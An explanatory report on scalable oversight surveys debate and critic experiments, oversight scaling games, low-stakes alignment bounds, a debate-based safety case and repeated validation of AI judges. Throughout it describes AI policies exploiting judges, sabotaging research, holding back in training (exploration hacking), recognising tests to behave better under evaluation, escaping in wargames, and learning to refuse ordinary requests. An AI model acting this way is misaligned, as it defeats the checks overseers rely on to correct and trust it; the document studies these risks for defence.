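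Training responds to differences in reward, so a policy's accuracy can rise even while the judge gets worse. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a judge at first accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. After the critic learns to exploit the judge, those rates fall to 30% and 10%. Correct answers are still three times as likely as wrong ones to be accepted, so training continues to favour them. A developer who validated the judge by the policy's improvement would be satisfied. But if the same judge were then used to filter outputs for release, it would reject 70% of the correct ones.

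Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic improves a judge's verdicts. They did no training. In each of five pairings, a stronger model proposed and criticised answers to programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a weaker model judged them. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones.

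| Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | +14.0 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | 68% and 59% | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

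Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the three pairings where both conditions held, the false-positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points and the judge rejected few additional correct answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had a criticism to read. Because the two conditions held or failed together in all five pairings, the results can't show whether one would be enough. The difference in problem-solving ability within a pair doesn't explain the pattern, since it was about 9 points both for the larger Qwen pair, where the critic helped, and for the GPT-OSS pair, where it didn't.

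Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for both conditions before relying on a critic. With a superhuman policy, a developer could still read transcripts to see whether the judge reruns a calculation or just repeats the critic's words. But measuring whether the critic spots wrong answers better than the judge does requires knowing which answers are wrong.

It isn't clear that the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested best-of-n selection, a substitute for training that needs less compute, on 28 programming, logic and formal-proof questions. Selecting solutions by a weak judge's score alone lowered accuracy in some settings, and adding a critic reduced the damage. Also selecting the most persuasive criticisms made no measurable difference. However, in preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, using an untrained critic worked no better than using none. The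 two results may be compatible, because a proposer in training can learn to answer a particular critic, while one that selects from a fixed set of solutions can't.

### Human reviewers and AI stand-ins

Most of these experiments use AI models as judges because people are slow and expensive. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of judge in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people across five conditions and wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic.

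Each participant first chose a statement. In the main debate condition, they then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each assigned to a different statement, and chose again. In another condition, called consultancy, a single copy argued for one statement, which could be the false one.

| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
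| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The 16-point improvement among people who read a debate is statistically significant, but they started below the 50% that guessing would produce. If they had abandoned their first answers and tossed a coin, they would have gained almost 9 of those points. The percentages correspond to 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it. By the usual formula, the final figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it isn't clearly above chance. The experiment gives good evidence that debate can make people doubt false beliefs, but weaker evidence that it leads them to the truth.

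Two further results suggest ways to get more accurate verdicts from human reviewers. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In a larger pool of participants who had read a debate, 61% were right overall, but among the 28% who were at least 85% confident, 75% were right. A developer could check the AI judge against only the confident verdicts, though people may feel confident mainly about easier outputs.

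The AI judges knew much more about the topics, so most of them had little to gain from a debate. Of the judges in the table, only GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B showed significant changes, and these went in opposite directions. The researchers also instructed models to begin with a false belief, to make them more like mistaken people. After these misled judges read the debates, their share of correct answers rose from 4% to 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but fell from 17% to 6% for GPT-5.2.

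AI stand-ins can therefore mislead a developer about how much human reviewers would benefit, and the choice of stand-in can determine whether the estimate shows a benefit or a harm. A plan has to be tested with the people or the specific AI judge it relies on. However, every commercial model in the table was far more accurate than the human judges after a debate.

Discussion among AI judges can also lead a judge to abandon a correct answer. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a copy that was alone in its answer gave it up 26% of the time when it was right and 18% of the time when it was wrong. However, panels of seven judges drawn from five different models improved through discussion, from 58% to 64%.

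*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces debate with cooperation. Two strong models that have reached different answers are asked to find the exact point in dispute and change their minds if the evidence warrants it. Weak judges then chose correctly 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after an ordinary debate. But the method assumes that the strong models reason honestly. When they come to agree, the judge mostly accepts their answer, so its accuracy depends mainly on theirs. The study also included only questions that at least one of the two models had answered correctly, which leaves out the mistakes that both models share.

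### Larger capability gaps

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how quickly oversight breaks down as the gap widens. They had many language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop or detect an opponent. They gave each model one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. The chance that the overseer wins is:

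probability = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

They then plotted these ratings against each model's Chatbot Arena rating, which they used as a measure of general ability. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model can play at all, then rise in a straight line, and level off once further ability brings no advantage. The fitted lines provide estimates for gaps wider than a developer could easily test. A gap of 400 points is about ten times the 38 points that the best reward model added to a policy in Frick and colleagues' experiment.

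| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | identify a player with a secret role | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | spot a hidden malicious change to a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

At this gap, the model predicts that debate would be barely more accurate than guessing. The figure for debate is much higher than the others, but a judge that picks a side at random is right half the time. The estimates fall further for stronger opponents, and for debate they level off at about 50%.

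These estimates already assume the best use of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of four steps succeeds 80% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

The games differ in how extra ability affects each side. In debate, better judges did better, but better debaters gained no advantage over the judge, probably because their opponents improved too. In the backdoor game, ability helped the attackers more than the overseers. More capable attackers were more likely to write working backdoors, but no better at hiding them. Success with a small ability gap in one game is therefore a poor guide to another, so developers would need to measure how each side improves on the task they care about.

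The numbers are rough. The opponents were prompted to deceive, and training could produce better deceivers. The estimates for nested oversight also assume the steps are independent, but an overseer that misses a flaw in one model might pass the same blind spot on to the next.

### Errors that nobody can locate

Even a perfect judge of small claims could fail if the critic can't show it where the error is. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe running debates with human debaters and judges, and finding that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated-arguments problem and had no solution at the time.

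The problem arises because debaters have to break long arguments into parts. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument may be short when written for another AI system to check but impossibly long when written for a person to check. Debaters therefore split the question into smaller ones, choose one, and repeat the process until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to check. The judge sees only this one path through the argument.

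A standard example is whether a very large number is prime. Fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its divisors. Suppose both debaters know from such a test that a 600-digit number isn't prime, but the judge can't follow the test. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime and splits this claim into 1,000 smaller ones, each stating that a certain range contains no divisor. If only one range contains a divisor, 999 of the smaller claims are true. The honest debater knows that one is false but can't tell which without finding the divisor, and that could be infeasible for any computer. If it picks a claim at random, it has a 99.9% chance of attacking a true one and losing.

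The critic can't win by insisting that the argument must contain an error somewhere, because a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes different rules. One model, the prover, divides the claim into parts as before. Its opponent, the estimator, assigns each part a probability of being true, and doesn't have to find the false part. The prover then has to challenge one of these probabilities, and the debate continues on that part.

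In the example, the estimator can give each of the 1,000 parts a 99.9% probability, which is consistent with one being false, and still give the main claim a very low probability. A prover that doesn't know which part is false can only challenge estimates that are off by 0.1 percentage points. If it divides a part into another 1,000 pieces in the same way, the estimates are off by at most one in a million. The prover therefore no longer benefits from hiding the error, even if the estimator never finds it.

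The guarantee applies only to answers that have a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of its parts shift slightly. An honest prover with a true answer might lose if its only argument needs every one of 1,000 claims to be exactly right. With a superhuman policy, the rules could therefore keep a judge from accepting false answers but also lead it to reject some of the policy's best work.

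This is a mathematical result about idealised debaters. The training experiments by Kenton and colleagues don't test it, because each debate consists of one solution, one criticism and at most one reply. Obfuscated arguments could become a problem only when solutions are too long for a judge to read in full, which is when people would most need the help.

### A method or a judge?

These experiments support using a critic to help a weaker judge on tasks with checkable answers. A critic can make the judge harder to exploit in mathematics, and it can reduce the number of wrong answers that some judges accept in programming and logic. But the experiments don't certify any particular judge for a superhuman policy. In the training experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the policy became only somewhat better than the judge, and both were Gemini models with similar training. Nobody knows whether the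 critic would help as much if the policy were much better than the judge.

Someone must also choose the method's settings, including the word limit, the number of rounds and how the critic is trained. The researchers could check their choices against the true answers. For research advice or policy analysis, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful AI judge, kept out of training, in place of true answers. That would help as long as such a judge exists and doesn't share the training judge's weaknesses. But GPT-OSS-120B had this role when policies learned to refuse ordinary requests, and those policies fooled it. For the most capable policy, there may be no stronger judge available.

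A better reason to trust assisted review would be evidence that reviewers reject bad work because of its actual faults. As Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws*, most studies of oversight measure only whether a judge reached the right verdict, and a judge can correctly reject a program because of a bug that isn't there. The paper's five datasets, which cover subjects from surgery to contract law, include expert descriptions of the errors. Some of the programming examples test whether a model detects a false explanation given for a correct verdict.

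Developers can extend this test a little beyond human ability by planting an error in work that has passed a formal check, such as a computer-verified proof, and asking assisted reviewers to find it. The developers would know where the error is even if none of them could have written the proof. Reviewers who find most planted errors, and reject few untouched proofs, are recognising real faults in work beyond their ability. But the policy's natural mistakes may be harder to spot than planted ones, especially after training has removed the ones a critic can explain to the judge. Strategic advice and new theories also have no formally checked original in which to plant an error.

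## Can repeated re-validation keep pace with training?

The best argument for relying on downstream validation as policies improve is that each result only has to hold until the next check. A developer could validate a judge on the current policy, train for a short time, then check the judge on the new policy's outputs and correct it before training further. The developer can tolerate discovering some errors late if they do little harm in the meantime.

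### When errors are affordable

A simple formula gives the cost of errors before a correction:

loss = errors per day × days until correction × harm per error

If a policy answers 10,000 customer questions a day and 0.5% of its answers contain a mistake that the judge misses, there are 50 missed mistakes a day. At $20 each, they cost the company $1,000 a day. Correcting the problem after 14 days limits the loss to $14,000. If the mistakes show up only in results two years later, the loss is $730,000, and if nobody ever notices them, it keeps growing. The delay before a correction includes the time needed to notice the problem, collect labels and retrain both the judge and the policy.

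Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, turns this idea into a mathematical argument. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that a developer cares only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The argument compares an AI system with an ideal one that always acts as intended:

1. Score each decision by how well things would go if the system made that decision and then acted as intended ever after. Let ρ be the largest difference that any one decision can make to this score.
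2. The system's total shortfall, compared with the ideal system, is then the sum of the shortfalls from its individual decisions.
3. In the theory of online learning, which studies systems that keep learning from new data, standard results keep this sum within a multiple of ρk√T. Here T is the number of decisions, and k is how many decisions pass before the system can learn from a given one.

Dividing by T gives an average shortfall of about ρk/√T per decision. If k is 100, the average is around 10% of ρ after a million decisions and 1% after 100 million, ignoring a constant factor. The system may do badly each time its work changes, but it adapts, and the shortfall from these periods becomes small when averaged over all its decisions.

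Mathematicians have proved this bound only for a class of simple learning problems that excludes neural networks, though Christiano thinks something similar probably holds for neural networks. For validating a judge, the assumption in step 1 that scores are exact matters more. The argument assumes that the training signal is right and shows that retraining can then cope with new situations. Christiano chose the low-stakes setting to isolate the problem of finding a good signal.

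Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, suggest a version of the bound for an imperfect signal:

total shortfall ≈ ρk√T + ρεT

The new term covers errors that training leaves in place, where ε is their share of all decisions. This term grows in proportion to T, so more experience doesn't reduce the average below ρε. With k = 100 and an ε of 1 in 1,000, the new term becomes the larger one after 10 billion decisions. Repeated training therefore removes the errors that the judge can detect, but the developer keeps incurring losses from the rest indefinitely.

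Low stakes also don't make a situation safe. Christiano describes a world in which safeguards prevent any sudden change, but conditions deteriorate through thousands of small steps that people can't understand. Each step does little harm, and none triggers a correction.

### A safety case built on continued training

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a research paper. The developer then resets the data centre.

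The developer first trains the agent through debate, using the prover-estimator rules that are meant to stop a debater from winning with an error nobody can locate. While the agent is in use, the developer uses debate to evaluate every answer and action, and retrains the agent at regular intervals with the same reward. The finished paper gets a more thorough check, in which a version of the model trained to assess papers debates the paper several times. The company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

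The argument that this is safe depends on four claims:

- Training has brought both debaters close to the best possible play.
- Debaters who play this well give wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
- Continued training keeps the error rate below a fixed limit during use.
- Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

Re-validation supports the claim about the error rate during use. The agent keeps training on new situations as they arise, so the developer doesn't have to show that debate training will carry over to them.

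The claim about harm holds only if sabotage takes several bad actions. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that every error is as harmful as it could be. Suppose a run contains 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1% and effective sabotage takes five errors. If errors are independent, about 0.4% of runs will contain at least five. But a limit on the average error rate doesn't make errors independent. An agent that made five errors in every fifth run and none in the others would have the same average, and 20% of its runs would contain enough errors for sabotage. Resetting the data centre is meant to stop one run from building on another, though Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

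Several other assumptions have little support so far. One is that the debaters don't engage in exploration hacking, which here means avoiding strong arguments during training so that the developer can't reinforce them. Nobody knows how to guarantee this. One proposed test freezes one debater and trains its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that debater probably wasn't holding back. Another assumption is that the people who settle the smallest questions in a debate, or the model that imitates them, make no large systematic errors. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the argument. They suggest comparing human verdicts with known answers in fields such as mathematics, but note that the results may not apply to questions without known answers.

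In high-stakes uses, the claims about error rate and harm both fail, because a few errors could cause a disaster before any retraining. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not yet strong even for low-stakes uses.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work on alignment safety cases more generally for treating them as justifications to be written after a system is finished. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power are expected to maintain a safety case throughout a system's life. Continued debate training partly meets this expectation, but the evidence about human verdicts would also need to be renewed regularly, because the questions that reach people will change as the agent improves.

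### A judge tested in four stages

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) put repeated validation into practice. It trained two policies, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to stop helping with harmful requests, using Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. A probability between 7% and 93% counts as uncertain, and a developer can send such a response to a stronger judge. The most dangerous errors are confident misses, harmful responses that Jev rates as less than 7% likely to be harmful, because they are never sent to a second judge.

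The protocol has four stages:

1. Before training, the developer fixes the wording of the judge's question and the confidence threshold. The threshold is the lowest one at which the judge's confident verdicts are at least 95% accurate on 100 labelled responses.
2. The judge then scores a larger set of responses that people have labelled, which shows the direction of its errors. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses and never confidently flagged a harmless one.
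3. During training, the developer measures whether confident misses become more or less common. A significant fall is a pass and a significant rise is a failure. Any other result goes to a human audit.
4. In the audit, two people label 200 responses from the end of training.

If the company behind the judge releases a new version, the developer repeats the second and third stages and checks that the old threshold still works. If the developer switches to a different judge, it has to go through all four stages. Rescoring 4,324 labelled responses with a new version of Jev cost 14 cents, so a team can afford the offline check after every update.

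#### Share and amount

To interpret the training stage, Lee and colleagues distinguish two measurements:

- share passed = confident misses ÷ all harmful responses
- amount passed = confident misses ÷ all responses to harmful prompts

The amount equals the share times the proportion of responses that are harmful, so it can fall while the share rises if harmful responses become rare enough. The table compares the first 50 training steps with steps 150 to 299 in four runs with the larger policy. Qwen3Guard, a separate AI model that played no part in the reward, classified which responses were harmful.

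| Reward | Harmful responses | Share passed | Amount passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability, first run | 10.3% → 3.0% | 14.3% → 18.1% | 1.48% → 0.54% |
| Jev's probability, second run | 13.9% → 4.0% | 12.5% → 32.1% | 1.74% → 1.30% |
| Jev's yes-or-no verdict, first run | 17.1% → 16.5% | 14.1% → 23.9% | 2.41% → 3.93% |
| Jev's yes-or-no verdict, second run | 19.5% → 12.4% | 10.3% → 30.2% | 2.00% → 3.74% |

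Lee and colleagues trained policies on Jev's probability in 11 runs, some with an added reward for helpfulness. The amount of harm that Jev passed fell in all 11 runs, significantly in seven, but the share of harm that it passed rose in nine. The share rose because training removed the harm that Jev detects faster than the harm it passes. A developer who looked only at the share would have concluded that the policy was exploiting the judge, although the policy was producing less harm of both kinds. The share is still worth tracking because it shows how much of the remaining harm the same judge can't correct.

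When the reward was a yes-or-no verdict from the same judge, the amount of harm the judge missed rose significantly in both runs. Yet the policies did better on HarmBench, a public test of whether a model complies with harmful requests, with compliance falling from 28.7% to about 16.5%. The reward would therefore have passed an ordinary downstream test even though it was increasing the harm the judge can't detect.

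#### Who checks the checks

The training stage needs far more labels than people could easily provide. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2.41% to 3.93% requires about 2,100 labelled responses from early in training and another 2,100 from late in training. Lee and colleagues had AI models do this labelling and kept human labels for the audit.

The AI models sometimes gave different results on whether a judge had passed. Qwen3Guard's labels showed almost no change in the amount of harm passed when WildGuard, an open judge, supplied the reward. GPT-OSS-120B's labels showed a rise in both runs, which was significant in one (from 0.95% to 2.01%). Most of the responses behind the rise began with a refusal and then gave the harmful content anyway. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe, so a developer using it alone would have missed the rise.

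In the human audit, the problem with Jev was smaller than the AI models had indicated. Of 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, people judged only 13.3% to be harmful. Across the whole audit, 10 responses that Jev had confidently passed received a final human label of harmful. GPT-4o-mini, the stronger judge for uncertain cases, caught none of them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, two much more capable models, each caught only one, the same one.

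This looks like a blind spot that all the judges share, but the human labels are not very reliable either. The two annotators agreed only slightly better than chance (kappa 0.21), and none of the 10 misses was labeled harmful by both. Some may be borderline responses that the judges classified reasonably. The audit also covered only two of the four runs that needed one.

The offline check takes minutes, but the training stage takes as long as a training run, which was about six hours on one chip for these small policies. With a leading model, a developer could take the measurements during the real run and stop if the amount of harm the judge passed rose. The developer would still not have the final verdict until most of the training was over.

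### Replacing the judge between rounds

A developer who finds a fault in a judge has to repair the judge and undo what the policy learned from it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested how well this works over four rounds with a policy of 410 million parameters. At the start of each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, and a large reward model labelled the answers in place of human raters. The researchers trained a new, much smaller reward model on these labels and used it as the judge for the next round of training.

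Training a new judge each round helped considerably. In the first round, true quality collapsed once the policy had moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round, quality at the same distance stayed well above the first-round level. Training each judge on the labels from every round so far, not just the latest, worked best. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth under every method tested.

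Training against the repaired judge often failed to fix the policy. Restarting from the original policy in each round was the most reliable method. When training continued from the latest policy instead, the policy exploited the new judge in the second round and never recovered. Its responses had become less varied, which left fewer good alternatives for training to reinforce. Moving the policy partway back toward its earlier state worked better on average but did not fix the worst runs.

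These failures are a problem for the low-stakes argument, which relies on further training to correct bad behaviour. A developer may instead have to return to an earlier version of the policy and discard the training done since. Developers can limit this loss by saving earlier versions and checking often enough that the last good one is recent.

Lyu and colleagues found that a policy that can no longer use one flaw may soon exploit another, so frequent checks are especially important. A review that takes experts a week can't keep up unless training pauses while they work.

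The simulation by Wolf and colleagues also had correct labels for each new policy's responses, since the large reward model defined what was correct. Singh and colleagues relied on known answers when they retrained their judges. But a developer might have nobody to supply the second round of labels for a superhuman policy's research advice.

### Judges that certify judges

If people can't label the new outputs, the developer could let each validated judge certify the next. People would check the first judge while they still could, the first judge would check the second, and so on as policies improved.

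Small changes can add up along such a chain. The two versions of Jev gave the same verdict on 98.2% to 99.3% of responses, depending on the dataset. After ten updates of that size, the latest judge could disagree with the original on 7% to 18% of responses. Some of the changes might be improvements, but agreement between neighbouring versions can't show which. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem in their offline test by comparing every version with the same human labels. But those labels become less relevant as policies write responses unlike the ones people labelled.

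Serious flaws can also enter one at a time. If each certification has a 5% chance of approving a judge with a new serious flaw that later judges don't detect, the chance that ten certifications introduce no such flaw is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

A chain can also preserve old mistakes. If the developer chooses each new judge by how often it agrees with the previous one, an exact copy of the previous judge will score higher than a more accurate one. Christiano, Cotra and Xu described the same bias for human labels.

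Jev's blind spot persisted after an update, and other models partly shared it. In the offline test, the old version confidently passed 30 harmful responses and the new version passed 29. Two other safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, confidently passed 15 and 16 of the original 30. If Llama Guard 3's errors were independent of Jev's, it would have passed only about three of them. A developer who replaced Jev with either classifier would therefore keep about half of the blind spot and introduce some new mistakes.

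Yang and colleagues describe a further danger when policies and judges develop together. The two may adapt to each other, and scores inside the loop can keep improving while performance on independent criteria stagnates or declines.

A chain is more trustworthy if the developer regularly tests its judges against outside evidence, such as formal proofs, experiments or field results. This evidence doesn't have to cover every output. If a result shows that the third judge accepted a type of faulty answer, the developer can test every later judge on the same type and retrain those that accept it. But if the result takes years to arrive, several more judges might have certified each other in the meantime.

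### Rare and severe failures

The loss formula works for a wrong answer that costs $20, but it is much less reassuring for a failure that kills someone once in 10,000 uses, because a single error may be unacceptable and ordinary sampling may never find it.

Suppose a developer checks 10,000 outputs and finds no severe failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

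p ≈ 3 ÷ 10,000

A clean record over 10,000 checks is therefore consistent with about 3,000 failures in 10 million uses. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10 million, the developer would need about 30 million checks without a failure.

Repeated validation doesn't automatically build such a record. Ten policies with 10,000 clean checks each give 100,000 in total, but the developer can combine them only if the policies fail at the same rate. If the newest policy has learned to do something the others couldn't, only its own 10,000 checks are clearly relevant.

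An AI judge makes large numbers of checks affordable. At the price Lee and colleagues paid, 30 million would cost less than $1,000. But the failure-rate calculation assumes the judge recognises every failure it sees. If it misses half of them at random, the highest failure rate compatible with finding none doubles. If it always misses a particular kind of failure, 30 million checks that find nothing are no evidence about how often that kind occurs.

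Developers can search for rare failures directly instead of waiting for them to appear in a random sample. Researchers did this when they trained opponents to defeat Go programs. Searching is a far more efficient way to find failures, but a search that finds none doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate, because nobody knows how likely it was to find the failures that exist.

### Tests that a policy can recognise

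All these calculations require the checked outputs to resemble the ones that people will use. A policy that behaves differently under evaluation breaks this requirement. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found that leading language models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and that some mention in their reasoning that they might be in a test. This ability makes it possible for a model to behave better in tests, though it doesn't mean that the model will.

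Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's own models, lists as a limitation that models' awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes. A developer can look for this awareness in a model's written reasoning, but a model might recognise a test without writing anything about it.

A policy that recognises when it is being tested could greatly distort its safety record. If it recognises 90% of tests and never fails in those, only 1,000 of 10,000 checks are informative. A clean record would then be compatible with 3 failures per 1,000 uses, or 30,000 in 10 million. The developer wouldn't know that the policy had recognised most of the tests, and would report 3 per 10,000 instead.

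Checking a random sample of real use avoids much of this problem, because the sampled outputs are representative of what people received. The low-stakes argument relies on this, since the system it describes learns from decisions that arise in practice. But a bad output may already have done harm by the time anyone checks it. The developer can accept that for minor errors and correct the policy afterwards, but severe errors have to be caught before the output takes effect, so the system must hold back some actions until a judge or a person approves them. A policy might still behave well only when it expects a check, so the developer also has to make the sampling hard to predict.

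### When safety depends on limited ability

Anthropic bases its assessment of misalignment on a series of claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to cause harm undetected. Other claims cover the models' alignment and the safeguards that would limit harm. Anthropic considers reversible and irreversible threats from internal use separately, which matches the distinction between errors that retraining can correct and those it can't.

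Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed these claims for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to consider the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

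Jurkovic and colleagues' review was fairly brief and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but the reviewers say that it redacted nothing and that none of their conclusions changed.

The assessment covers much more than AI judges, but it illustrates a weakness in repeated validation. If a policy can't sabotage research undetected, a developer can tolerate a judge that would miss sophisticated sabotage. Each successful check then adds to a good safety record, even though none has tested the judge against a policy that could sabotage research undetected. Once a new policy can, the earlier record is little help, and the developer needs evidence that the judge and the other safeguards work.

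A developer whose safety argument relies on a policy's limited ability therefore has to measure that ability again for every new policy. The measurement may be too low if the policy recognises the test or doesn't try its best. Anthropic also lists the possibility that relevant abilities change suddenly as models grow. In that case, a policy could become capable enough between two checks that the safety argument fails, even if the developer has kept to the schedule.
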